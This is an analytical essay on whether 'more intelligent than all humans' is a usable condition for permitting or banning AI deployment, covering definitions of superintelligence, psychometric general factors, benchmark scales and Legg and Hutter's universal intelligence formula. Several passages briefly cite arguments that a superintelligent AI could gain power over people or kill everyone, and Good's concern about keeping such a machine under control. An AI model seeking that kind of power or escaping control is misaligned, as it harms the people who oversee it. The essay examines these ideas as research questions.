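# What it would mean for an AI system to be more intelligent than all humans, and whether that can serve as a condition for deployment

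## What the condition says and what could be wrong with it

Some people want to use "this system is more intelligent than all humans" as a condition in decisions about artificial intelligence (AI). Some would let a system act with less supervision once it meets the condition, and others would forbid anyone to build a system that meets it. Such a system is usually called a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance across virtually all domains. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for lay readers, uses nearly the same wording as the condition, "a mind that is much more intelligent than any human". A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means an AI with roughly human breadth and level of ability, though authors disagree about which human and which abilities.

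The claim that an AI system is more intelligent than all humans has the same parts as a simpler claim, that Maria is faster than everyone in her running club. To check the claim about Maria, someone has to know the attribute (speed over some distance), the comparison class (the club's members), the relation (a shorter time, perhaps by more than the stopwatch's error) and the test (a race on a certain day). Runners seldom spell these out because everyone in the club already knows them. In the claim about AI, the attribute is intelligence, the comparison class is all humans, the relation is "more", and the test is whatever procedure would show the claim to be true, but there is no shared custom that fills in the details. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) makes the same point about a weaker claim, that a system is better than the average human at cognitive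 tasks. Anyone who makes that claim has already chosen which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort, usually without saying so.

### Four definitions side by side

The oldest definition still in regular use comes from a British statistician. I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He had an argument in view. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. (The argument needs superiority only at designing machines. Good's "all" is a good deal wider than that.)

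Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines a different term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes a scale of performance levels. A system at level 2 performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, at level 3 the 90th, and at level 4 the 99th. A system at level 5 "outperforms 100% of humans", and the paper calls it artificial superintelligence if it does so across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

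| | Intelligence | All humans | More | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | All intellectual activities, no list | Any individual, however clever | "Far surpass", no size | None |
| Bostrom (2014) | "Virtually all domains of interest", no list | "Humans", unspecified | "Greatly exceeds", no size | None |
| OpenAI's Charter | Most economically valuable work | "Humans", unspecified | "Outperform", no size | None |
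| Morris and colleagues, level 5 | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills; no list | 100% of humans | "Outperforms", no size | Properties of a good test, but no test |

Good is the clearest of the four about which humans the system must surpass. Bostrom's choice has shifted. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, an essay from the 1990s, he wrote of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he again used the best human brains as the comparison in 2009, writing for the website Edge. By 2014 he had changed this to "humans". A system could greatly exceed ordinary people in almost everything and still be worse at chemistry than the best chemist, so the later wording, taken literally, is easier to satisfy, though he probably did not intend that.

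The figure of 100% is ambiguous, because Morris and colleagues take their percentiles from a sample of adults who have the relevant skill. They would compare a system's English writing, for example, only with that of people literate and fluent in English. Beating everyone in a sample of two hundred translators is much easier than beating the best translator alive. Their treatment of AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, suggests that they mean the harder standard. They rate it as superhuman at its single task because it does better than the world's top scientists.

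OpenAI has meanwhile moved on from its Charter without replacing the Charter's definition of AGI. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI. A policy paper that OpenAI published the same month does define superintelligence, but two accounts of it differ on what the AI must outperform. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* (Goldman, 2026) describes AI that can outperform the smartest humans. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's bar is the smartest humans with AI to help them. That bar is higher, and it rises whenever the AI helping them improves. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets the bar higher still, at large groups of experts.

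"More" is also hard to define, even for a single task. Two competent players of tic-tac-toe always draw, so no machine can outperform a competent human at it. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, a reference entry by one of the founders of research on AI alignment, therefore allows ties where nobody could do better. Under his definition, in every cognitive domain, a superintelligence must be either better than all humans by a significant margin or optimal. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) uses a weaker relation, under which a superhuman system must beat a human player in at least one game and lose to that player in none. The system must also play no worse than average, as judged by human experts. The paper concedes that "superhuman" has no clear meaning in some games where one side's gain is not the other's loss. For example, if a negotiator wins more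 for herself but leaves the two sides with less in total, people can reasonably disagree about whether she played better.

Morris and colleagues declined to propose a test because they thought designing one was immensely complex and would need many perspectives. They did think a system should have to reach a given level on a very high share of the tasks, though probably not all. So a level 5 system would have to outperform 100% of people, but probably not on every task.

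None of this means that the blanks cannot be filled. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) fills all four. Its attribute is the quality of a system's work on a fixed battery of tasks, sorted into families. Its comparison class is a vetted set of expert teams (or the best existing automated systems) working under the same constraints. For each family $F$ it defines a standardized margin

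$$m(F) = \frac{q_A(F) - q_H(F)}{\sigma_\Delta(F)},$$

where $q_A$ and $q_H$ are the average quality of the AI's work and of the experts' work, and $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The AI counts as superhuman in a family when $m$ reaches a chosen threshold, for instance 2. Superintelligence requires significant margins across all the families, along with further conditions on self-improvement, coordination and physical embodiment.

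The formula requires confidence that there is a lead, however small, whereas Good and Bostrom wanted a large one. Suppose, for example, that quality runs from 0 to 1, a family has 100 tasks, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1. Then $\sigma_\Delta$ is 0.01, and an average lead of 0.02 is enough. With 10,000 tasks, $\sigma_\Delta$ falls to 0.001, and a lead of 0.002 is enough. A minimum lead would be easy to add, but somebody would have to choose it, as somebody had to choose the battery and the experts.

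### Five complaints

Critics who call the condition meaningless or useless tend not to distinguish between five complaints: that it is undefined, vague, relative, unmeasurable, or well defined but set in the wrong place. These complaints need different answers, and they cannot all be true. For example, if no fact settles whether a system is more intelligent than all humans, then there is no fact that we are failing to measure.

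One objection is that the condition is undefined, meaning that no fact about a system would settle whether it qualifies, just as no fact about a tenant would settle whether she has "good energy". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of Bostrom's book, comes close to this objection when it says that "we don't understand what we mean by 'intelligence.'" Aguilera Briones makes a more careful version by using evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on a psychological test battery or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be judged under the economic definition because there was too little data on whether AI was replacing workers. Aguilera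 Briones expects that more evidence about capabilities will not by itself end such disputes, because people who disagree about what counts as intelligence partly disagree about what to value. That seems right about the word "intelligence", but most of these definitions were clear enough to test the claim. The objection is therefore strong when the condition is stated without a definition, but weak once its drafters have chosen one and written it down.

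"Far", "greatly" and "virtually all" are vague in the same way as "heavily" in "We'll cancel the picnic if it rains heavily". Drizzle doesn't count and a cloudburst does, but people could disagree about a steady rain even if they knew exactly how much had fallen. Some cases are still clear, and nobody needs a sharper concept to see that the best chess programs play better than any person. Rule-makers can also replace a vague word with a number if they accept a somewhat arbitrary threshold. How much the vagueness matters depends on how long AI systems stay in the borderline region. It is a minor problem if they pass through in a few months, but if they stay for years, most deployment decisions will fall within that region.

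Whether an AI system is more intelligent than all humans depends on the tasks being compared, just as whether a car is faster than a bicycle depends on the route. The car is faster on a motorway, but often not across a city centre at rush hour. Once the tasks are named, the question about intelligence also has a plain answer. The essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) supports this objection, even though it argues for closing the gates to AGI and superintelligence and so needs to be able to define them. Its chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* grants that people differ too much for there to be any one "human level", and that an AI would be far beyond people in some abilities and well below them in others. The chapter still calls it "quite crucial" to be able to discuss levels and thresholds.

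There is a good argument for that position. A system that does better than every person at every task comes out ahead whichever tasks anyone picks and however they weigh them, so the plain sentence is clear enough to act on. The difficulty is with systems that fall short of that extreme, because the result still depends on which tasks are chosen and how they are weighed. Unless AI reaches the extreme in a single jump, regulators and buyers will have to judge those systems first.

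Someone who calls the condition unmeasurable is saying that "more intelligent than all humans" is either true or false of a system, but that nobody can check which. Testing eight billion people is impossible. In chess it is also unnecessary, because a match against the strongest players tells us about everyone below them. No ranking of that kind exists for consoling a friend or judging whether a business partner is honest. Morris and colleagues add that nobody can list all the tasks a general intelligence could do. To show that a system is not at a given level, they conclude, testers need only find tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. If a system passes nearly everything, including new tasks that the testers keep adding, Morris and colleagues would accept the level "for practical purposes", on the assumption that any undiscovered failures are too odd to matter. Whether that assumption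 is safe depends on what is at stake, since an odd failure in a system that runs a power grid could matter a lot.

The last complaint is that the condition is the wrong bar, and no work on the other four will answer it. A babysitter's exam marks are exact and easy to compare, but they have little to do with whether the child will be safe. Good saw this problem from the start. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and his definition of such a machine doesn't include docility. The bar may also be too high. Yudkowsky expects most of the problems of keeping advanced AI in line with human purposes to appear before full superintelligence, which he thinks is usually enough to produce such a problem but rarely necessary for it. A rule that applies only at superintelligence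 would then come too late for most of them.

### Rules that permit and rules that forbid

The consequences of a mistake depend on whether the condition is used to permit or to prohibit. A permissive condition allows deployment or trust only once a system has passed a given bar, as a driving test does for drivers. A prohibitive condition forbids building or deploying a system that passes the bar, much as a weight limit keeps heavy lorries off a bridge. *Keep the Future Human* calls for a prohibitive condition, as do several bills and public statements against superintelligence.

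Morris and colleagues propose a scheme that comes close to a permissive condition. They pair their ladder with levels of autonomy, and in their view fully autonomous AI becomes a realistic option only around levels 4 and 5. But they write that capability "unlocks" autonomy and does not determine it, so people may build a very capable system and still decide not to let it act alone. They also assume that a fully autonomous system acts in line with human intentions without constant oversight and consults people when it should. This is a second requirement in addition to the level, much like Good's docility.

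Testers can wrongly place a system above the bar (a false pass) or below it (a missed pass). Under a permissive condition, the false pass is the dangerous error. For example, a hospital might let a system overrule its doctors because it beat them on an exam, and the system might then fail on the kinds of patient that the exam left out. A missed pass would delay a useful system, which can also do harm, but the hospital could test again. Under a prohibitive condition, the missed pass is the dangerous error because it lets through a system that the rule was meant to stop, while a false pass blocks a harmless one.

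A cautious drafter should therefore fill in the four parts differently for a permissive rule than for a ban. Suppose the comparison class is all humans combined. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had talked of superintelligence in this way, as AI "more intelligent than all humans put together". That wording is strict in a permissive rule, because hardly any system would qualify. In a ban it is lax, because a system could outdo every living scientist individually and remain legal as long as it fell short of all humans combined. A cautious regulator would also count borderline cases as below the bar under a permissive rule and above it under a ban. A company that wants to release its system has reason to exaggerate the system's abilities under a permissive rule and to play them down under a ban.

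## Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Calling one system "more intelligent" than another means treating intelligence as a quantity, like height. Genewein and colleagues, for example, write of AI developing "along the continuum of machine intelligence", with superintelligence further along than human-level systems. The best evidence that intelligence might be a single quantity comes from research on mental tests, which began with people more than a century ago and now includes AI models.

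### What a general factor is

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who did well on one mental test usually did well on others. Later researchers found the same pattern in many countries and with many kinds of test. For instance, someone with a large vocabulary is likely to be better than average at imagining how a shape would look if it were rotated. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and measure its strength with correlations. A correlation of 1 between two tests means that you can work out anyone's score on one from their score on the other, and 0 means that one score is no guide to the other. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation between two mental tests as about 0.45 to 0.50.

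Factor analysis is a way of working out whether a few unobserved variables could produce a table of correlations. Suppose a psychologist gives three tests to a thousand people and finds these correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Turning shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Turning shapes | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

She guesses that one general ability, $g$, lies behind all three, so that a person's score on test $i$ is

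$$z_i = \lambda_i\, g + e_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is how far the person's score is from the average, in standard deviations, and $g$ is the person's general ability in the same units. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the test depends on $g$, and $e_i$ covers everything else that affects the score, such as practice at that test or luck. If the $e_i$ are unrelated to $g$ and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. She can therefore solve for the loading of vocabulary:

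$$\lambda_V^2 = \frac{0.56 \times 0.48}{0.42} = 0.64, \qquad \lambda_V = 0.8.$$

The other loadings are 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for turning shapes. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variance in that test's scores (roughly, how much people's scores differ) that $g$ accounts for. The three shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, which average about 50%. Ilić and Gignac give 40 to 50% as the usual figure for people.

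The psychologist had only three correlations from which to find three loadings, so she could have made almost any table of positive correlations fit. A fourth test lets her check whether one factor is enough. Suppose map reading correlates 0.40 with vocabulary and 0.35 with arithmetic. If $g$ alone explains the correlations, map reading must have a loading of 0.5 and should correlate 0.30 with turning shapes. If the real correlation is 0.55, the two spatial tests have something in common besides $g$, and she needs a narrower spatial factor as well.

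Psychologists have done this with hundreds of sets of tests, and Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory organises the results in three layers. As *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* describes it, $g$ is at the top and about eight broad abilities lie below it. They include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), comprehension-knowledge, working memory, visual processing and processing speed. The bottom layer holds more than 80 narrow abilities, such as deduction and knowledge of words. Other versions list about sixteen broad abilities. (Some recent scores for AGI use these broad abilities as a checklist.)

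The psychologists the theory is named after disagreed about its top layer, $g$. According to *Giftedness*, the theory dates from 1997, when Kevin McGrew combined John Carroll's model, which included $g$, with Raymond Cattell and John Horn's, which did not. Horn thought $g$ was a statistical abstraction that did not correspond to any ability or mechanism in the brain. Carroll thought it might well have a biological basis, but *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* quotes him as unsure whether it was "merely a mathematical artifact".

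Correlations between test scores cannot settle whether intelligence is a single quantity, because different mechanisms could produce the same correlations. The scores may share a single cause, such as a more efficient brain. Each test may instead draw on many small mental processes, so that any two tests overlap. Or abilities may help one another grow, an idea called mutualism. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* supports mutualism with data on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with higher vocabulary scores later gained more in reasoning, and those with higher reasoning scores gained more in vocabulary. If mutualism is the whole explanation, $g$ is a useful summary of many abilities, much as a cost-of-living index summarizes many prices, and is not itself an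 ability.

Whatever its cause, $g$ is useful for comparing people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that it strongly predicts job performance, education and health. General factors from different sets of tests also correlate above 0.95, so the choice among good sets matters little. If the deployment condition compared only people with people, a single number would work fairly well.

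### Why g does not rank different kinds of mind

The number $g$ summarises how the members of a group differ from one another. Each score in the example is a distance from the group's average, so if everyone could answer ten more questions on every test, the averages would rise but the correlations and everyone's $g$ would stay the same. A group of identical people would have no $g$, even though they could all think, because there would be no differences to summarise. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* similarly argues that $g$-theory is good at explaining individual differences but offers "no clues whatsoever" about how the mind is built or how it develops.

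Other animals have general factors too. Ilić and Gignac cite studies of orangutans, dogs and deer, and Krakauer cites one of mice. But if a dog is in the top 1% of dogs and a woman is in the top 1% of women, those rankings don't show which of them is more intelligent. Comparing them would require tests that both can take and a reason to think the tests measure the same ability in both.

Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, have long had this problem. Naturalists once arranged animals on a single ladder from worms up to people. Most comparative psychologists now reject the ladder, because living species are cousins on a branching tree and each has abilities that suit the way it lives. For example, dogs are better than chimpanzees at finding food that a person points to, while chimpanzees are far better at using tools. Which is more intelligent depends on how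 much weight one gives to each skill. *Intelligence?* (Downes, 2026) quotes a book by Nik Bear Brown that also treats intelligence in all animals as "a family of distinct capacities".

Some species can still be ranked by intelligence. People do better than mice on so many mental tasks that hardly anyone would weight the tasks in a way that put mice ahead. But a single ranking doesn't work for animals whose strengths differ, and many AI systems have had strengths very different from ours.

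### General factors among AI models

Several groups have repeated Spearman's exercise with AI models in place of children and benchmarks (standard tests for AI) in place of school tests. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next piece of a text, and concluded that the abilities of language models are "not monolithic". Ilić and Gignac found one large general factor and a smaller one for reading and specialised knowledge. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found one general factor, as did Krakauer.

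| Study | AI models | Tests | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82%, by three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66%, by the general factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75%, by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, by one component |

The percentages in the last column depend partly on the method, so they don't by themselves show that intelligence is more of a single thing in AI than in people. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most. That sum also includes some of the variation peculiar to each test. On the three-test table above, principal component analysis gives 66%, while factor analysis gives 50%.

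The choice of tests also affects the result. Ilić and Gignac used no spatial tests, which they acknowledge may have inflated their general factor. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a method for rating the abilities that AI tests demand, attributes the conflict between findings of one factor and three partly to test sets that were not diverse enough. It adds that AI may need different tests from people, just as children need different tests from adults.

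A general factor can also appear because the test-takers are at different stages of development. Among children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary, shoe size and long jump distance would correlate strongly because all three increase with age. AI models also tend to improve at everything from one year to the next. When Krakauer removed this time trend from the scores, the share of variance the factor explained fell from 90% to 77%, which is still high. Krakauer also found signs that the factor has weakened as some developers have begun to specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend.

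Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a weaker general dimension, which accounts for about half the variance in a more diverse set of benchmarks. It also finds a faint second dimension that distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which are good at long tasks with software but worse at vision and mathematics. The post offers two explanations for the general dimension, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all.

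The difference matters a good deal for deployment. A system that beats people on every test we have is likely to beat them on untested tasks too in the deep world, but in the contingent world it may be no better at those tasks than it was before its developer began optimising for the tests. The post treats the Claude dimension as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence. That seems right, though such spending would also make sense if training on one task helped with many others.

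Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one numerical scale. They assumed that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer then searches for the values that best fit 1,324 known scores. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, and Ho and colleagues chose to put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of understanding sentences.

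The scale is useful because it allows comparisons between models that never took the same tests. It also predicts scores fairly well on benchmarks that many models have taken. But Ho and colleagues assumed a single number for simplicity, and they say that one number cannot really capture capability. Claude models, for instance, do better than the scale predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

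None of these factors measures how AI models compare with people. Ilić and Gignac point out that general intelligence, as psychologists use the term, exists at every level of ability. A group of weak models could have a very strong general factor, as long as the better ones were better at everything. A group of models that all scored 100% would have no general factor, because their scores would not differ.

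### Putting people on the same scale

A researcher could try to place people on the scale by giving them the same benchmarks and estimating $C$ for them. That works only if the benchmarks have measurement invariance, which means that two test-takers with the same underlying ability have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to. An arithmetic problem about cricket averages would fail in a comparison of English and American children, because an American child might get it wrong through not knowing cricket. In the formula above, measurement invariance means that each benchmark has the same difficulty $D_b$ and steepness $\alpha_b$ for people as for AI models.

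Experiments by Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that this was not true of ten models from 2025. In one test, the player looks for tokens hidden in boxes and loses marks for reopening boxes that cannot hold one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 when they had to remember their moves and 0.98 when they could see a record of them, so the hard part was remembering. The models had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on the hardest version with pictures. GPT-5 scored 0.63 from pictures alone and 0.99 when text accompanied the pictures, although the text contained no new information about the boxes.

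Haznitrama and colleagues also used Raven's matrices, a test of finding the missing piece of a pattern. People scored 81% on the picture version (in an earlier study) and 43% on a text version made of letters and symbols. The models tended to do better with text, and GPT-5 got 54% of the multiple-choice text puzzles right. Whether GPT-5 was ahead of people therefore depended on the test and its format. But under the formula, whichever has the higher $C$ must do at least as well on every benchmark, so no pair of $C$ values, one for GPT-5 and one for these people, could fit the results.

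This evidence is limited because only nine people took the text puzzles, and a proper check of measurement invariance would need far more. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to score lower on the same test versions that people scored lower on, while the other eight models showed either no such match or the reverse pattern. The mismatch between models and people may therefore shrink as models improve, and newer models have since replaced all ten.

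One way to avoid the problem is to compare performance instead of underlying ability. We don't need measurement invariance to know that a chess program beats the world champion, because winning at chess is what we want to know about. Similarly, a hospital could compare how often an AI system and its radiologists miss tumours on the same scans. But the result would apply only to tumours on similar scans, and the hospital could not treat it as a measure of general intelligence that also covers talking to frightened patients.

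### Ranks and amounts

Even if one scale fit both people and AI, it might only rank them. On such an ordinal scale, a higher number means more intelligence, but the gaps between numbers have no fixed meaning. An interval scale, such as Celsius, has equal steps, so going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as going from 20°C to 30°C.

In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, the essayist Mike Brock (2026) argues that intelligence tests give us ranks that we misread as amounts. He relies on the psychologist Joel Michell, who held that the amounts of a quantity must add together as well as have an order, as the lengths of two planks do when the planks are laid end to end. An IQ is a person's distance from the average of a reference group, on a scale with no zero, so it makes no sense to say that someone with an IQ of 140 is twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. Brock compares this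 with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by their ability to scratch one another. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) makes the same case about measures of AI, including the scale that Ho and colleagues built. The steps on that scale are equal because of the S-shaped curve they chose, and Lewis notes that other curves can fit the scores just as well. Psychologists similarly make IQ scores follow a bell curve, so the gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145 by convention.

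This matters more for some definitions of superintelligence than for others. Suppose that on some test an average person scores 10, the best person 20 and an AI system 28. The AI's lead over the best person (8) is smaller than the best person's lead over the average (10). If the scale is only ordinal, we could equally well square every score, which gives 100, 400 and 784. The AI's lead (384) is then larger than the best person's (300). Whether the AI "greatly exceeds" the best person, as Bostrom's definition requires, could therefore depend on which set of scores we use.

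The AI ranks first either way, though. "More intelligent than all humans" requires only a ranking, and Lewis accepts that benchmark scores are a rough guide to which of two models is better. Brock writes of intelligence that "the assumption that it comes in quantities has never been earned". He may be right, but his point counts much less against "more" than against "far surpasses" and graphs that show intelligence growing at a steady rate. The greater difficulty for "more" is that people and AI may rank differently on different tests.

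### Naming something before defining it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would probably kill us all, think intelligence can be a meaningful concept without a precise definition. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, part of the book's online supplement, they observe that humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. They use "intelligence" as a label for whatever it is about human brains that lets us build particle accelerators and write novels. Similarly, people made fire before they understood combustion, and a forest fire can burn someone who knows no chemistry.

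Scott Alexander similarly defends the word "intelligence" in the Astral Codex Ten post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*. He describes ordinary concepts as "bundles of useful correlations". We can say that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother without believing in a pure essence of strength, because people who are strong in one way tend to be strong in others.

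According to a summary in The New Atlantis, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The size of a box has three dimensions, and a shipping container is still bigger than a shoebox because it is larger in every dimension. We have to specify length or volume only when we compare a long, thin box with a short, fat one. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* takes the more careful position that any reduction of general intelligence to a single linear quantity is arbitrary. An arbitrary measure can still work as a rule, as a voting age does.

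Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that the word "intelligence" refers to something real. But a condition for deployment also needs a threshold, and the concept may not be precise enough to set one. In conversation, we can call one person stronger than another without specifying a test, but a gym that admitted only people stronger than Mike Tyson would have to decide whether to test applicants with a barbell, a punchbag or a rope. Similarly, everyone knew that fire was dangerous long before there was any chemistry, but officials who regulate the storage of paint thinner need its flash point, the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour to catch light.

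The comparison with mice and chimpanzees is especially unhelpful for drawing a line at the top of the human range. Humans are so far ahead of mice that nearly every reasonable measure of intelligence gives the same answer, but near the level of the best humans, the choice of tests and weights can change the answer. Everyone would agree that an AI system as far beyond us as we are beyond mice had crossed the line, but waiting until then would be much too late for a ban, especially if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what such a system would do.

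Nobel Prize winners also had schools, laboratories and several centuries of other people's chemistry to build on. Neither a chimpanzee nor a human who grew up alone in a forest would win a Nobel Prize. So part of the difference between us and chimpanzees comes from human societies rather than individual brains, and it is unclear whether an AI system would have to surpass an individual brain or a whole society.

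Animal comparisons also leave out how intelligence becomes power. Bostrom has argued that intelligence gives humans power over other animals, including gorillas, whose fate depends on us, and that machines more intelligent than us could have similar power over us. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, replies that anyone making this argument has to identify what the machine can accomplish, and then explain how those accomplishments would give it power over people who may oppose it. That is a fair demand to make of anyone who wants to write a rule, since they would then know what to test for, but it isn't a reason to think that AI is safe.

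Yudkowsky and Soares partly meet it. They use "intelligence" to mean what a system can do, regardless of how it works internally, and they ask what will happen when AI is superhuman at scientific discovery, technological development, social manipulation or strategic planning. A regulator who shared their fears could write a rule about those four abilities without deciding whether they add up to one quantity.

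## A universal formula for intelligence and its limits

A general factor can't put a person and a machine on the same scale. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a formula that can, at least in theory. The paper condenses experts' definitions of intelligence into one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula expresses this ability as a single number for any agent, whether a person, a dog or a program. "More intelligent than all humans" would then mean precisely that the system's number is higher than any person's.

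### How the formula works

An agent receives information and chooses actions. An environment is whatever the agent acts on, and it sends back observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a right guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. We can describe almost any game, exam or job in this way.

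The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

In this formula, $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments, those that a computer program could simulate. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The agent's score is the sum of its expected rewards in all the environments, each multiplied by the environment's weight, $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

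A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print it in a loop. A string of a trillion random digits almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a simple game counts for far more than a complex one.

Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward people for using this principle. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits and gives 58 as the next number. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports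 the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

The formula ranks simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. A crude program that tries actions and remembers which ones earned rewards scores higher, because it earns some reward in a great many simple environments. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every computable environment, updates their probabilities as it learns, and picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward. No computer could run AIXI, but Genewein and colleagues use it as the far end of the continuum on which they place human-level AI and superintelligence.

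Unlike IQ, the score doesn't depend on who else took the test, and its units have a concrete meaning. It is the reward an agent can expect in an environment chosen at random, with most of the probability on simple environments.

### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A program that plays by the rules of chess takes many lines in most languages, but would take one word in a language with a built-in chess command. Legg and Hutter must therefore measure complexity on a particular reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and has its own language.

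The choice of machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose there are only two environments, a guessing game and a maze. One agent, the guesser, earns the full reward of 1 in the guessing game and nothing in the maze. Another agent, the navigator, does the reverse. On machine P, the guessing game has a complexity of 2 bits and the maze has a complexity of 5 bits. On machine Q, the two values are swapped.

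| | Weight of guessing game | Weight of maze | Guesser's score | Navigator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine P | $2^{-2} = 1/4$ | $2^{-5} = 1/32$ | 1/4 | 1/32 |
| Machine Q | $2^{-5} = 1/32$ | $2^{-2} = 1/4$ | 1/32 | 1/4 |

The guesser scores eight times as much as the navigator on machine P but only an eighth as much on machine Q, though neither agent has changed.

Mathematicians usually worry little about the reference machine, because switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any complexity. That number is the length of a program that makes the new machine simulate the old one. A thousand extra bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a string of a trillion random digits. But in the formula for intelligence, a thousand bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of $2^{1000}$. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new machine could change how agents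 rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as people used simple machines.

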